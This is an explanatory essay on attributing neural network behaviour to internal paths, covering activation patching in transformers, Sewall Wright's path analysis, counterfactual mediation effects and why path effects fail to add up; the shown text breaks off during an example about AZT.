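# Attributing neural network behaviour to internal paths, and the limits recurrence sets

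## Networks as graphs, and what a path through one is

A neural network computes its output in many small steps, each of which takes numbers from earlier steps and passes new numbers on. Information can usually travel from any piece of the input to the output along many routes. Path attribution is the attempt to work out how much each route contributes to a given behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by examining its internal calculations. Much of the theory behind path attribution comes from statistics, where researchers studied the question long before neural networks existed.

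Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give an example of why the route matters. A language model may refuse a request because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because of something superficial, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The output is the same either way, but a model that relies on toxicity will probably refuse the right requests elsewhere too, while one that reacts to the group's name probably will not.

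### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular input are the network's activations. Its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

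Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. An attention head computes three vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information the head moves. The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these units are the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard test model in this field, has 12 layers with 12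 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

What makes transformers convenient for path analysis is the way the components connect. A component does not replace the vector it receives; it adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer k as two additions:

h′(k) = h(k−1) + Attn(h(k−1))

h(k) = h′(k) + MLP(h′(k))

Here h(k−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below, and Attn is the summed output of the layer's heads. Substituting each layer into the next shows that the vector at the top equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. A contribution from layer 2 is still available to layer 11 unless a component in between subtracts it.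 Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do roughly that, by writing the negative of what they read. A token's vector also has a direct path to the output that skips every layer. By itself, this path can supply only statistics about neighbouring words, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The equations omit a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters a component. For a fixed input, rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same factor, and most analyses treat it as harmless. However, the factor changes with the input.

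### The forward pass as a graph

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and a computational graph is a diagram of that run. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the nodes are functions and the arrows are the values that pass between them. A path is a chain of arrows from an input to an output.

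The researcher chooses how much detail the graph shows. A node can be a whole attention layer, a single head, or a single head at one token position, as long as the graph still computes the same function. Claims about paths can only refer to paths in the graph, so if each node is a whole layer, the researcher cannot state that a behaviour runs through one head.

The graph of an ordinary transformer is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows returns to its starting node. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how activation flows from shallow layers to deep ones, and from earlier tokens to the same or later tokens. Each component reads only what lower components have written, so every arrow leads upward. The graph stays acyclic even when the model generates a long text, because each new word becomes an extra input at a new position, where the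 calculation starts again from the bottom.

An acyclic graph of this kind has the same form as the causal graphs used in statistics, in which an arrow means that changing one thing can change another. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat a network's computational graph as a complete causal graph of how the input produces the output. Interpretability researchers know every arrow in the network and can set any activation to any value, whereas epidemiologists have to guess at many of their arrows and can rarely intervene on them.

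### Four paths, and then very many

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a small network as their running example, and it is large enough to show most of the difficulties:

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The functions f0 and f1 are an earlier and a later layer, and the plus signs are the additions to the residual stream. The input x occurs four times, and each occurrence marks the start of a path:

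- x → output, skipping both layers
- x → f0 → output
- x → f1 → output
- x → f0 → f1 → output

We can distinguish the paths by giving each occurrence of the input its own label and writing the network as f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0. If all four labels take the same input, this is the original network. If only x3 takes a different input, the only change is in what passes through f0 and then f1. Path patching, an experiment on chosen paths that later sections describe, uses this relabelling.

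Unless f1 is linear, however, only two of the four paths add separate amounts to the output, namely x and f0(x). The other two meet at f1, whose output does not split into a part for each. For example, if f0(x) = 2x, f1(z) = z² and x = 1, then f1 receives 2 from f0 and 1 from the skip connection, and returns 3² = 9. It would have returned 4 for the 2 alone and 1 for the 1 alone. The remaining 4 arises only because both inputs arrived together, and there is no obvious path to credit it to.

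The number of paths also grows fast. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted the paths in image-recognition networks where each block adds its output to its input. A path can either enter or skip each block, so a network of n blocks has 2^n paths. The number of blocks a path enters follows a binomial distribution, so only one path enters every block and most enter about half. A network of 54 blocks has about 18 million billion paths, and more than 95% of them enter 19 to 35 blocks.

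Deleting one block from a residual network removes half the paths through it. Veit and colleagues found that deleting a single block from a trained residual network barely reduced its performance, except for the few blocks that lower the image's resolution, where the drop was modest. Deleting any one layer from VGG, an older design with a single path from input to output, reduced performance to chance. The skip connections therefore give information other usable routes when a block is missing.

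GPT-2 small has 24 components that add to the residual stream, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. A path can go through or skip each one, which gives about 17 million paths. If each head is its own node, a path has 13 options at an attention layer (any of 12 heads, or none) and two at an MLP. That makes 26 options per block and roughly 10^17 paths over the whole network, too many to test one at a time, even without distinguishing token positions.

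### Patching one activation

The basic experiment works on components and needs a behaviour to study. A favourite is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced together with a circuit of attention heads that they proposed as its mechanism. The model receives a sentence such as

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

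and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

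This sentence is the clean input. The experiment also needs a counterfactual input (many papers say "corrupted"), a matched sentence that differs in the feature of interest. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary":

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The answer is now "John". If the score is still "Mary" minus "John", it should fall to about −3.6 on average, because the altered sentence is an ordinary example of the task.

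Activation patching first runs the model on one sentence and saves its activations. It then runs the model on the other sentence, but overwrites the activation at one component with the saved one, lets everything downstream recompute, and records the logit difference. This second run is repeated for each component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects only that a person's name should come next will have much the same activation on both sentences, so patching it will have little or no effect, however much the model needs it.

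The choice of counterfactual can change the result. Some early experiments added random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a matched sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", patching groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. With noise, the effect peaked sharply around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with a matched replacement, where it barely stood out. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend matched replacements.

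Patching can run in two directions. Denoising inserts a component's clean value into the counterfactual run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Noising inserts the component's counterfactual value into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Zhang and Nanda report denoising results on a scale where 0 is the counterfactual run's logit difference and 1 is the clean run's. If these are −3.56 and 3.56, a patched run with a logit difference of zero has recovered half of the behaviour.

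The two directions give different numbers in the small network. Let the clean input be x = 1 and the counterfactual x = 0, with f0(x) = 2x and f1(z) = z² as before, so that the outputs are 12 and 0. Inserting the clean value of f0, which is 2, into the counterfactual run gives an output of 4 + 2 = 6. Removing it from the clean run leaves 1 + 1 = 2, a loss of 10. So f0 is responsible for 6 or 10 of the 12, depending on the direction, and the gap is the 4 that f1 produced from both of its inputs together. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities in general. They agree if everything downstream of the component is linear, up to an added constant, over the range in question.

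Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, inserting the clean value of A alone restores nothing, because B is still wrong, while removing either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, inserting either restores the behaviour, and removing either does no harm because the other remains. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a real language model, GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the name only after the heads that normally copy it have been disabled. Someone who had only run removals could easily have concluded that a head that normally copies the name was unimportant.

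### Networks that feed back into themselves

All of this assumes a graph without cycles. A network is recurrent if some of its results return to operations that helped to produce them. This can happen in at least three ways, which Mozer and colleagues warn are easily confused. The classic recurrent network carries a state from word to word. It computes each new state from the previous state and the next word, s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), and so compresses what it has read into a vector of fixed size. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output before it answers, so two layers looped eight times give a depth of 16 layers while using only two layers' weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines four such models: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted version of Llama. A latent-reasoning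 model feeds an output vector back in as its next input, often several times before it takes in another word. Unlike a written chain of reasoning, this leaves no text to read. Part of the appeal of recurrence is that an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it is tracking something and each update depends on the last, each update must happen in a deeper layer, until no layers are left. An analyst can remove the cycles by drawing a separate copy of the network for every pass (unrolling), though this has a drawback.

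Even in a network without cycles, patching a component does not isolate a single path. Patching the clean value of f0 into the counterfactual run affects the output both directly and through f1, and the experiment measures only their combined effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that a skip connection carries the input past every component in a transformer. Here it carries the unpatched input past f0, so f1 operates on a mixture of the two sentences. This leaves open when a behaviour can be attributed to one path rather than another.

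## Classical path analysis: adding up products of coefficients

If every function in a network were linear, each path would contribute a fixed multiple of the input, and the contributions would add up to the whole effect. Sewall Wright, a geneticist who worked on animal breeding at the US Department of Agriculture, developed the method for this case in papers from 1918 onwards. He described it most fully in "Correlation and causation" (1921). Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, calls the method the earliest precursor of the causal graphs that statisticians use today.

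Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity and how much from environment. A correlation could not separate the two, because it is "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Littermates may look alike because they have the same parents or because they developed in the same womb, and a single correlation combines both effects.

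### Diagrams and coefficients

Wright began by drawing a diagram of the causes he assumed. In a path diagram, a single-headed arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and a double-headed arrow means that two variables are correlated for reasons the diagram does not specify. In the guinea pig diagram, each animal's coat pattern has arrows pointing to it from its heredity (H), the environment that littermates share before birth (E), and a remainder (D) that Wright took to be mostly irregularities in development. Other arrows run from each parent to its germ cells and from the germ cells to the heredity of the offspring.

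Each arrow has a number, its path coefficient. To compare causes measured in different units, Wright subtracted each variable's mean and divided by its standard deviation, written σ. If y is a linear function of several causes, and β is the ordinary regression coefficient of one cause z, then the path coefficient from z to y is

p = β × σ(z) / σ(y)

The path coefficient from z to y is the number of standard deviations by which y changes, on average, when z rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay fixed. If the causes are uncorrelated, the square of each coefficient is that cause's share of the variance in y. The shares add up to 1, so for the coat patterns h² + e² + d² = 1. Each pair of correlated causes adds a term to this sum, which can be negative and equals twice the product of their coefficients and their correlation.

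### Tracing a correlation

The central result of path analysis is that a correlation between two variables equals a sum over the paths that connect them. Suppose that x0 depends on x2 and x3, with all variables standardised:

x0 = p2·x2 + p3·x3 + residual

Multiply both sides by another variable, x1, and average over the population. The average product of two standardised variables is their correlation, so if the residual is uncorrelated with x1,

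r01 = p2·r12 + p3·r13

The same step then expands r12 and r13, and repeating it back along the arrows leaves only path coefficients and the values on double-headed arrows. Each connecting path contributes the product of the numbers along it.

Wright's tracing rules determine which paths count. In the 1934 version that Dong quotes, a path may go back along the arrows and then forward, but never forward and then back, and it may include at most one double-headed arrow. A path that went forward and then back would pass through a common effect, which does not make its causes correlated. For example, heredity and environment both affect an animal's coat pattern, but that does not make them correlated.

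Three paths connect the coat patterns of two littermates: one through the father, one through the mother and one through their shared environment. Let a be the coefficient from a germ cell to the offspring's heredity and b the coefficient from a parent to the germ cell. Each path through a parent runs up from one littermate and down to the other, so it contributes h × a × b × b × a × h. For unrelated parents, Mendelian theory gives ab = ½, and the correlation is

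r = h²/4 + h²/4 + e²

Wright attributed 42.2% of the variance in a randomly mated group to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which leaves about 0.3% for the shared environment. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.21 between littermates, nearly all of which comes through the parents.

Neither littermate's coat affects the other's, so the whole correlation comes from common causes. An effect can travel only along a directed path, which follows every arrow forward. Alwin and Hauser (1975), in *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis*, explain this distinction between associations and effects for sociologists and divide effects into direct and indirect ones. All paths in a computational graph are directed.

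### Adding up the directed paths

For directed paths we can keep the original units and write the sum as a formula. Take the small network from the previous section,

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

but with two linear functions, f0(x) = 2x and f1(z) = 0.5z. Let B be the matrix of direct effects, with the coefficient of the arrow from node j to node i in row i and column j. The entries that are not zero all lie in this part of it:

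| | from x | from f0 | from f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to f0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| to f1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| to output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matrix multiplication sums products over intermediate nodes, so each entry of B² adds up the products of coefficients along all two-arrow paths between a pair of nodes. Two such paths lead from x to the output, one through f0 (2 × 1) and one through f1 (0.5 × 1), so the entry is 2.5. B³ covers the three-arrow paths. The only one runs from x through f0 and f1 to the output, and it contributes 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. B⁴ is zero because a path with four arrows needs five nodes and the network has four.

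The total effect is therefore B + B² + B³, and a similar sum works for any acyclic graph. With n nodes no path has more than n − 1 arrows, so Bⁿ = 0. Let S = I + B + B² + ... + Bⁿ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out, all the middle terms cancel:

(I − B)S = I − Bⁿ = I

Hence S = (I − B)⁻¹, and

total effects = B + B² + B³ + ... = (I − B)⁻¹ − I

Subtracting I removes the path with no arrows from each node to itself. In a graph with cycles, the powers of B may never reach zero, and the sum may or may not converge. Statisticians call models without cycles "recursive", which can confuse readers who know the word from programming. Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin use it in this sense in *Recursive Causal Models*, and describe which variables must be independent in such a model once others are held fixed.

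The four paths from x to the output contribute:

- x → output: 1
- x → f0 → output: 2
- x → f1 → output: 0.5
- x → f0 → f1 → output: 1

The path products add up to 4.5. Running the network on x = 1 gives the same answer: f0 returns 2, f1 receives 3 and returns 1.5, and the output is 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5. Switching a path from x = 0 to x = 1 adds the same amount whatever the other paths carry, so the order of switching doesn't matter.

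The total is also (1 + 2) × (1 + 0.5), with one factor per layer, and multiplying out the brackets gives the four path products. The sum over paths in a linear network is therefore easy to compute even when there are many paths. With 24 such layers, multiplying 24 factors would give the sum over all of the about 17 million paths.

### What the statistician has to assume

Wright knew none of his coefficients in advance. The method gives one equation for each observed correlation, plus equations for complete determination. The analyst solves these for the coefficients, but there are often too few equations to determine them all.

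An example in Wright's *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931) shows how much the conclusions depend on the diagram. The psychologist Barbara Burks collected IQ scores for about 200 adopted children, about 100 children living with their own parents, and the parents of both groups. She also had a grade for each home. An ordinary regression on parental IQ and home environment gave the home a coefficient of +0.35 for the adopted children and −0.13 for the others. Read causally, these coefficients mean that a better home raised the scores of adopted children but lowered those of children living with their own parents.

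Wright argued that the regression had left out a cause. Heredity affects a child's score, and among children living with their own parents it is also correlated with the parents' scores and the quality of the home. Adding heredity to the diagram for these children produced five unknowns and only four equations. Wright considered exposing this gap a merit of the method. To supply the missing equation, he assumed that a home of a given quality had the same effect in both groups, and the contradiction disappeared. The solution still depended on treating heredity as the only other cause, although Wright admitted that the adoption data could not separate heredity from unmeasured parts of the environment.

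Wright carried over the ordinary regression coefficient from the adopted children because a standardised coefficient also depends on how the causes vary together in a particular population. Similarly, a network weight is the same on every dataset, but if we standardised it using the standard deviations of the activations, it would change with the choice of prompts.

The data are often not enough to determine which path diagram is correct. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022), an appendix to a genetics textbook, gives three diagrams for the same measurements of seed weight, height, leaf area, leaf number and seed production in plants. In one, seed weight influences leaf area directly, while in another it does so only through height. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* warns that a diagram that fits the data may still show the wrong causes.

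### Niles's objection

Henry Niles, a follower of the statistician Karl Pearson, attacked the method in 1922. Pearson held that causation was only the limiting case of perfect correlation, and Niles concluded that there was no real difference between the two. Niles also thought it a "basic fallacy" to suppose that anyone could set up in advance "a comparatively simple graphic system" that truly represented how the variables acted on each other. He argued that every cause has causes of its own, so a complete diagram would have to cover the whole universe.

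Niles also gave examples in which path analysis seemed to produce impossible coefficients. Dong says Niles derived the wrong equations from diagrams drawn without arrowheads, an omission Niles later blamed on the draughtsman.

Wright replied in 1923 that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that path coefficients could deduce causes from correlations. He said that one had to know the causes first, and that in practice one could isolate a small part of the universe well enough. Niles answered that the mathematics was sound given the assumptions, but that he did not accept them. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, conclude that the dispute was mainly about which systems the method could be applied to.

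The argument about the diagram had some merit. Dong explains that isolating part of the world is justified if the outside influences on it are independent of one another, but this justification was not available to Wright. Many later users of path analysis knew less about their causes than Wright knew about inheritance. In *From Association to Causation via Regression*, Freedman (1997) judged that social scientists had tried for nearly a century to deduce causes from regression without success, and that the models' mathematics tended to obscure their assumptions.

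### The same arithmetic in a trained network

Most of Niles's case does not apply to the full computational graph of a neural network, where researchers know every arrow and can test any effect by changing an activation. The graph also has no hidden common causes, because the weights and the input determine every activation, and the weights' history affects the output only through their values.

Niles's doubt about simple diagrams applies again when researchers simplify a model's graph. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification includes only 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Knowing the full graph does not guarantee that the smaller one represents it well, so researchers have to test the smaller graph.

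Setting activations can reveal effects that can't be identified from recorded activations alone. If someone runs the linear example on many inputs and only records the activations, a regression of f1 on f0 gives a coefficient of 0.75, since f0 returns 2x and f1 returns 1.5x. The true effect of f0 on f1 is 0.5, and the excess comes from x, which feeds both. Wright's remedy would be to include x in the regression, but that fails here because f0 is always exactly twice x. The data are equally compatible with an effect of 0.5, 0.75 or any other number, however many runs there are. A single intervention is enough to identify the effect. With x held at 1, raising f0 from 2 to 3 raises f1 by 0.5.

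Path analysis also usually divides up the differences between individuals, while most network attribution divides up the output on one input, or the change between two. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* gives an example that, like the residual stream, is a sum of terms. A pigeon's weight on day 26 is its weight on day 2 plus its gains over four six-day periods, so every ordinary coefficient is 1. Across 100 feral pigeons, the squared path coefficients of the five terms add up to about 168% of the variance in final weight. Correlations between the terms bring the total back to 100%, and the largest correction arises because birds that gained more in the first period tended to gain less in the third. These correlations don't affect the attribution for a single pigeon, where a gain of 60 grams contributes 60 grams to the final weight. In a network, a head that added the same vector on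 every prompt would explain none of the variance, though the model might fail without it.

In other respects the network is harder to analyse. Breeders already had names for Wright's variables, such as coat pattern and heredity. In GPT-2 small, an arrow between components carries a vector of 768 numbers, so its coefficient would be a matrix, and the vector's individual numbers have no agreed meaning. If we ignore the normalisation step, we could rotate every vector in the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and get the same outputs from different numbers. We may therefore know the exact figure for a path without knowing what information travelled along it.

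The larger difficulty is that networks are not linear. Dong lists linearity and non-interacting causes among the idealisations of Wright's method, and notes that neither always holds in biology, because the effect of a gene can depend on the environment. If f1(z) = 0.5z is replaced with f1(z) = z², as in the previous section, the coefficient of an arrow into f1 becomes the slope of z², which is 2z and so depends on the input. At x = 1, f1 receives 3 and the slope is 6, so the four paths have products of 1, 2, 6 and 12, which add up to 21. At x = 0 the slope is zero, and the products add up to 3. The output rises by 12 between those two inputs.

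## Defining the effect of a path by counterfactuals

A product of slopes describes how the output responds to a very small change around one input. To attribute the whole rise of 12 between x = 0 and x = 1, we need a definition that works for large changes and for functions of any shape. Statisticians found one by asking what the output would have been if only part of the change in the input had reached it. This question is counterfactual because it concerns a situation that did not occur.

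*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) used this approach to separate the direct effect of an exposure on disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first appeared in 2001) extended it to chosen paths through a causal graph.

### Direct and indirect effects

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between giving it and withholding it, with patients taking aspirin as they normally would.

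To find the direct effect, we have to hold the aspirin dose fixed. We could prescribe the same dose to everyone, which gives the controlled direct effect, or keep each patient at the dose they would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect. The two can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient would take no aspirin if untreated, but the controlled direct effect at an ordinary dose of aspirin is positive. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the controlled effect, but attribution needs the natural effect because the aim is to find how much of an observed improvement came from the drug itself.

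Holding variables fixed cannot isolate an indirect effect, since no dose of aspirin stops the drug from acting directly on the disease. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery must then come through the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the direct and indirect effects are both zero for the patient above, even though the treatment cures them.

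### The interaction between a component and the rest

The same definitions apply to a component of a network. Take the small network again, with f0(x) = 2x and f1(z) = z²:

output = (f0(x) + x)² + f0(x) + x

Let f0 be the mediator, the intermediate step whose role we want to measure. Write Y(i, j) for the output when f0 receives the input j and everything else receives the input i. There are four possible runs: Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(0, 1) = 6, Y(1, 0) = 2 and Y(1, 1) = 12. Taking x = 0 as the baseline, they give four effects:

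| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 12 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 6 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | 10 |

The pure indirect effect comes from switching f0 on while the rest stays at the baseline, and the total indirect effect from switching f0 off while the rest stays on. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

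interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) = 4

If we add the two pure effects to this, the middle terms cancel, and what remains is the total effect. Hence

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

or 12 = 6 + 2 + 4. The interaction can also be negative. If two components do the same job and either is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, the pure effects are 1 and 1, the total effect is 1, and the interaction is −1.

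Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply this identity to activation patching. With the counterfactual input as the baseline, denoising measures a component's pure indirect effect, and noising measures its total indirect effect.

The term "natural indirect effect", which many papers use, is ambiguous. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, which is 6 for f0. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele and use it for the total indirect effect, which is 10 for f0. The choice of baseline adds to the confusion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the clean input as the reference and describe noising as a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense. For a change from x = 1 to x = 0, the pure indirect effect of f0 is 2 − 12 = −10, which is the negative of the total indirect effect for the change from x = 0 to x = 1. Two papers can therefore run the same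 experiment and both call the result a natural indirect effect while using different definitions.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. If the functions are smooth,

interaction = (change in the component) × (average curvature) × (change in what bypasses it)

The curvature is the second derivative of the output with respect to the residual stream. In the small network, the output of f0 changes by 2, the skip connection's value changes by 1, and the second derivative of z² + z is 2, so the interaction is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. When the values are vectors instead of single numbers, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives. The formula implies that two nearly identical prompts will usually give a small interaction. In GPT-2, the interaction is large enough on some tasks to change which heads appear most important.

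### A separate input for every path

The pure indirect effect of f0 combines two paths, one straight to the output and one through f1. Pearl's path-specific effect separates them. The analyst selects the arrows on the path or paths of interest. Each function receives live values along the selected arrows, and along all other arrows it receives the values they would carry under the reference input. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing the input in this modified system.

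For the path x → f0 → f1 → output, with 0 as the reference, f1 receives 2 from f0 and 0 from the skip connection, and returns 4. The other two terms in the output stay at their reference values of 0, so the path-specific effect is 4. The path x → f0 → output has an effect of 2, and in this case the two effects add up to the pure indirect effect of 6.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtain path-specific effects by rewriting the graph, using a procedure they named Treeify:

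1. Find a node whose output goes to more than one place. In the small network, the sum f0(x) + x goes both to f1 and to the output.
2. Give each destination its own copy of that node and of everything that feeds it. Now f1 has one copy of f0(x) + x, and the output has another.
3. Repeat until every node has only one destination. Within each copy of the sum, x still goes to two places, f0 and the addition, so x splits in two again.

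The result is a tree with four copies of x, one for each path, and the order of copying makes no difference. (On a graph with a cycle the copying would never end.) In algebra, the tree is the relabelled formula from before:

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

We can now choose an input for each copy. Suppose a researcher believes that f1 does not use f0's output. If the belief is right, changing x3 from 1 to 0 in the clean run should leave the output at 12. The output falls to 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, so the belief is wrong. To test whether a whole set of paths is unimportant, the researcher changes the inputs to all of those paths together.

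Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same counterfactual input for every path. If three components compute the same function and a later node averages their outputs, a shared input gives an average that the node could produce in an ordinary run, whereas three different inputs give a mixture that may not correspond to any real input, and later layers may respond to it strangely. A shared input also lets the effects of paths cancel. If f0(x) is close to −x, the path through f0 and the path around it each have a sizeable effect but together contribute almost nothing, and using the same counterfactual input for both will show this. Sharing also saves computation, because the software can calculate f0 on the counterfactual input once and reuse the result. Without this reuse, Treeify would be impractical on a model with as many paths as GPT-2 small.

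Copying nodes also allows finer choices than selecting arrows. Suppose the network had a third layer, f2, and we wanted to study only these two paths:

- x → f0 → f1 → f2 → output
- x → f1 → output

Selecting arrows in the graph cannot isolate the two paths x → f0 → f1 → f2 → output and x → f1 → output. Their arrows also form x → f1 → f2 → output and x → f0 → f1 → output, so the selection would include all four paths. When the graph is expanded into a tree, the copy of f1 that feeds f2 is separate from the copy that feeds the output, and each can receive different inputs.

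### Why the effects of paths do not add up

Each path in the small network now has a well-defined effect, but its size depends on the state of the other paths:

| Path | Switched on alone | Switched off alone | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x → f0 → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x → f1 → output | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum | 8 | 16 | 12 |

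The first column starts with every path at x = 0 and switches on one at a time, resetting it before the next. The sum is 4 less than the total effect because it omits the 4 that f1 adds only when both of its inputs are on. The second column starts with every path at x = 1 and switches off one at a time. Switching off either path through f1 removes the extra 4, so this column includes it twice and the sum is 4 too high.

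If we switch the paths on in sequence and leave them on, the steps always add up to 12, but the credit depends on the order. If x → f1 → output goes first, it gets 1 and the path through both functions gets 8. In the opposite order, they get 5 and 4. Nothing in the network makes one order more correct than the other.

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, worked out how many such decompositions exist. With two mediators, the first of which can affect the second as f0 affects f1, there are four paths. Each path has eight possible effects, one for every combination of on and off among the other three. Choosing one effect per path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. In general only 24 of these equal the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can be switched on. In the small network many of the 24 coincide, because only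 the order of the two paths through f1 matters. With n ordered mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions, so one mediator gives 2 and three give 40,320. For the 24 components of GPT-2 small, the number has more than 100 million digits.

Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over all 24 decompositions, which gives the last column of the table. The weights are the same as in the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a group's joint earnings by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. The averages must add up to 12 because the effects in each decomposition do. However, averaging is a convention for sharing out the interaction, and here it gives half of the extra 4 to each path. With one mediator, the averages correspond to the results of a particular randomised experiment, but Daniel and colleagues know of no similarly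 intuitive interpretation with two or more. They recommend reporting how much the effects vary across the decompositions as well as the averages.

Average contributions alone cannot show whether paths interact. If f1(z) were 3z instead of z², it would still return 0 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, so the two networks would give the same outputs on both inputs. With 3z, the paths contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6 whatever the order, so there is no interaction. With z², the paths do interact, but their average contributions are the same four numbers. The difference appears only when f1 receives 1 or 2, which happens in patched runs but not when the whole network receives 0 or 1.

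The first two columns are also not lower and upper limits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With three such components, switching on only one changes nothing, because one vote is not a majority, and switching off only one changes nothing, because two votes remain. Both sums are therefore zero, although switching all three changes the result. Averaging over orders gives each component a third of the credit.

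The interaction can instead be reported separately. Gao, Li and Luo (2022) develop decompositions of this type in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. For the small network, this could mean reporting path effects of 1, 2, 1 and 4, plus an interaction of 4 between the last two.

Another solution, proposed by Daniel and colleagues, is to group the two paths that pass through the second mediator. In the small network, the direct path then contributes 1, the path through f0 alone contributes 2, and the two paths through f1 together contribute 9. These add up to 12 in any order, because the three groups are combined only by addition. The drawback is that we no longer know how much of the 9 came through f0, though this doesn't matter if we only want to know whether f1 is involved.

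### The recanting witness

Even apart from the interaction, a natural direct effect is hard to measure in people. Researchers would have to give a patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without it. That requires testing the patient twice, which is rarely possible. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Researchers in such a trial observe each participant with and without the drug, but never on the drug with the aspirin intake of an untreated patient.

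*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the AIDS drug AZT to explain another reason some path-specific effects cannot be identified. In the paper's simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so we need to know what the same patient's pneumonia would be with AZT, for the direct path, and without AZT, for the path through antibiotics.

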